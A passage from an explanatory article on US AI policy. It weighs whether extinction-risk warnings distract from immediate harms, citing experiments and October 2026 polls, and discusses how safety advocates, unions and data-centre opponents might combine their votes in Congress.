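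No single committee covers all the goals. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, hasn't taken a position. Without a joint committee, one group of legislators may set safety rules while another sets workplace rules and a third deals with electricity. Tinbergen's officials would have the same problem if each controlled one instrument and they never met. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can help write bills but can't pass them.

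Trahan may go ahead with her revision of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. Sanders plans to reintroduce his proposed ban on superintelligence in January. In a speech on 2 December, he discussed the danger of extinction together with job losses, privacy and children's well-being, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

### Do the goals compete for attention?

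Some critics think talk of extinction makes people forget the harm AI already does. In one version of their argument, warnings about extinction make AI sound powerful, which attracts investment, and the excitement distracts everyone from problems such as biased hiring software. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the warnings, and more investment doesn't have to mean less concern about present harm.

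For *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how news headlines about AI affect the public. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, dealt with immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or described AI's benefits.

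The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harm. Participants were already more concerned about immediate harm than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, because the researchers decided in advance how to analyse the results and the samples were large. It doesn't show what happens after years of such headlines.

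It also can't show how legislators behave. A participant can worry about two things without worrying less about either, but a committee that spends 15 of its 20 hearing days on rogue agents has five left for dismissal software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the experiments leave open how institutions set agendas and divide money and expertise.

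California's record fits both views. In the autumn of 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a safety law, and vetoed the first No Robo Bosses bill. A critic could call that distraction, but Newsom said he objected to the bill's notice requirements, and he signed a narrower version a year later. A better test would compare how much time and money many legislatures spent on each problem before and after the risk of extinction became a prominent topic.

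### What the polls asked

A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026 also suggests that Americans hold several worries about AI at once. It surveyed 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 84% of the voters saw AI as a threat to American workers and 62% said it could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, so at least 46% held both views. A Taiwanese report on the same poll, 聯合新聞網's *對AI疑慮升高？* (2026), adds that 56% supported limits on building data centres, with support at 69% among Democrats, 55% among independents and 43% among Republicans.

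The wording makes a large difference. In another October poll, which Ipsos conducted for ABC News and the Washington Post, only 33% rated human extinction a "high risk" of AI's growth, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 73% for AI hacking into secure computers, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone can believe that AI *could* endanger humanity without thinking that the risk is high. Quoting only the 62% therefore makes the public sound more alarmed than it is, while quoting only the 33% makes it sound less alarmed.

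An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, asked adults how important various goals should be for the government. According to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important. But people could call every goal important, so the answers don't show which one they would give up.

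In September, Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether it was more important to develop AI "safely and responsibly" or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% chose the first and 23% the second. Hardly anyone is against safety and responsibility in general, and the pollsters didn't say what people would have to give up for them. Congress would learn more from asking whether people would accept a six-month delay in better medical software for a given reduction in risk, or pay $5 more a month for electricity so that data centres used clean power.

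Polls also show little about which level of government people want to act. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found voters almost evenly divided over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. These results don't show clear support for either a federal ceiling or a federal floor.

Donors, party leaders and well-organised local groups also influence how legislators vote. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. A new member who wants to respond can't tell from that figure whether her voters are worried about human extinction or higher electricity bills.

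### A coalition of critics

Safety advocates, unions and opponents of data centres could have more influence together, and some of them have tried to cooperate. The environmental group Food and Water Watch advised Senator Sanders's office on the data-centre moratorium. Its policy director, Mitch Jones, told Mother Jones (2026) that it made sense for the bill to focus mainly on AI's dangers to society. In September several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the superintelligence ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

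The alliance even crosses party lines. That month the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten appeared with Sanders and Steve Bannon, a right-wing ally of Trump, at an event called the Pro-Human Assembly. Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, reports that the two men agree that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is moving too slowly. The World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) condemned the event as an alliance with fascists. It is a hostile source, but its reaction shows that such a partnership can alienate people on the left.

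The partners' most secure common demand is that Congress not block state laws. Unions want to keep laws like SB 947, many safety advocates want to keep SB 53, and data-centre campaigners have their own reason to oppose federal interference. AI Now Institute's *AI Regulation* argues that rules for data centres and rules for AI belong together, and it objects to federal attempts to block state laws. The three groups can also agree on protecting employees who report dangers and on publishing more about what companies do.

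They disagree about remedies and facts, such as whether data centres use too much water and whether AI could cause extinction. Understanding AI reports that after a joint protest in Britain in February, Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, complained to his readers about a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he didn't want to support. Construction workers earn money from the data centres that local campaigners want to stop. A safety advocate might accept a federal ban on stricter state rules in return for strict tests of frontier models, even if campaigners for local control saw the deal as a betrayal.

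They also compete in elections. In a North Carolina primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee, while a political fund led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported Foushee, who narrowly won.

In June the critics of the Great American AI Act could oppose it without agreeing on an alternative, but to pass a law they would have to agree on its contents or promise to vote for one another's proposals. Suppose 120 House members care most about catastrophe, 90 about workers and 80 about data centres. No group has the 218 votes needed for a majority, but together they have 290, enough to override a veto in the House.

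If legislators voted on three separate bills, the group whose bill passed first could stop supporting the other two. One combined bill would prevent this, but it would give opponents more to attack, and a legislator who wanted safety tests might not vote for a bill that also included a moratorium on construction. The groups could instead push for separate bills that take effect only when all three have become law. Safety advocates would then have to decide how long they were willing to wait for the other two bills to pass.
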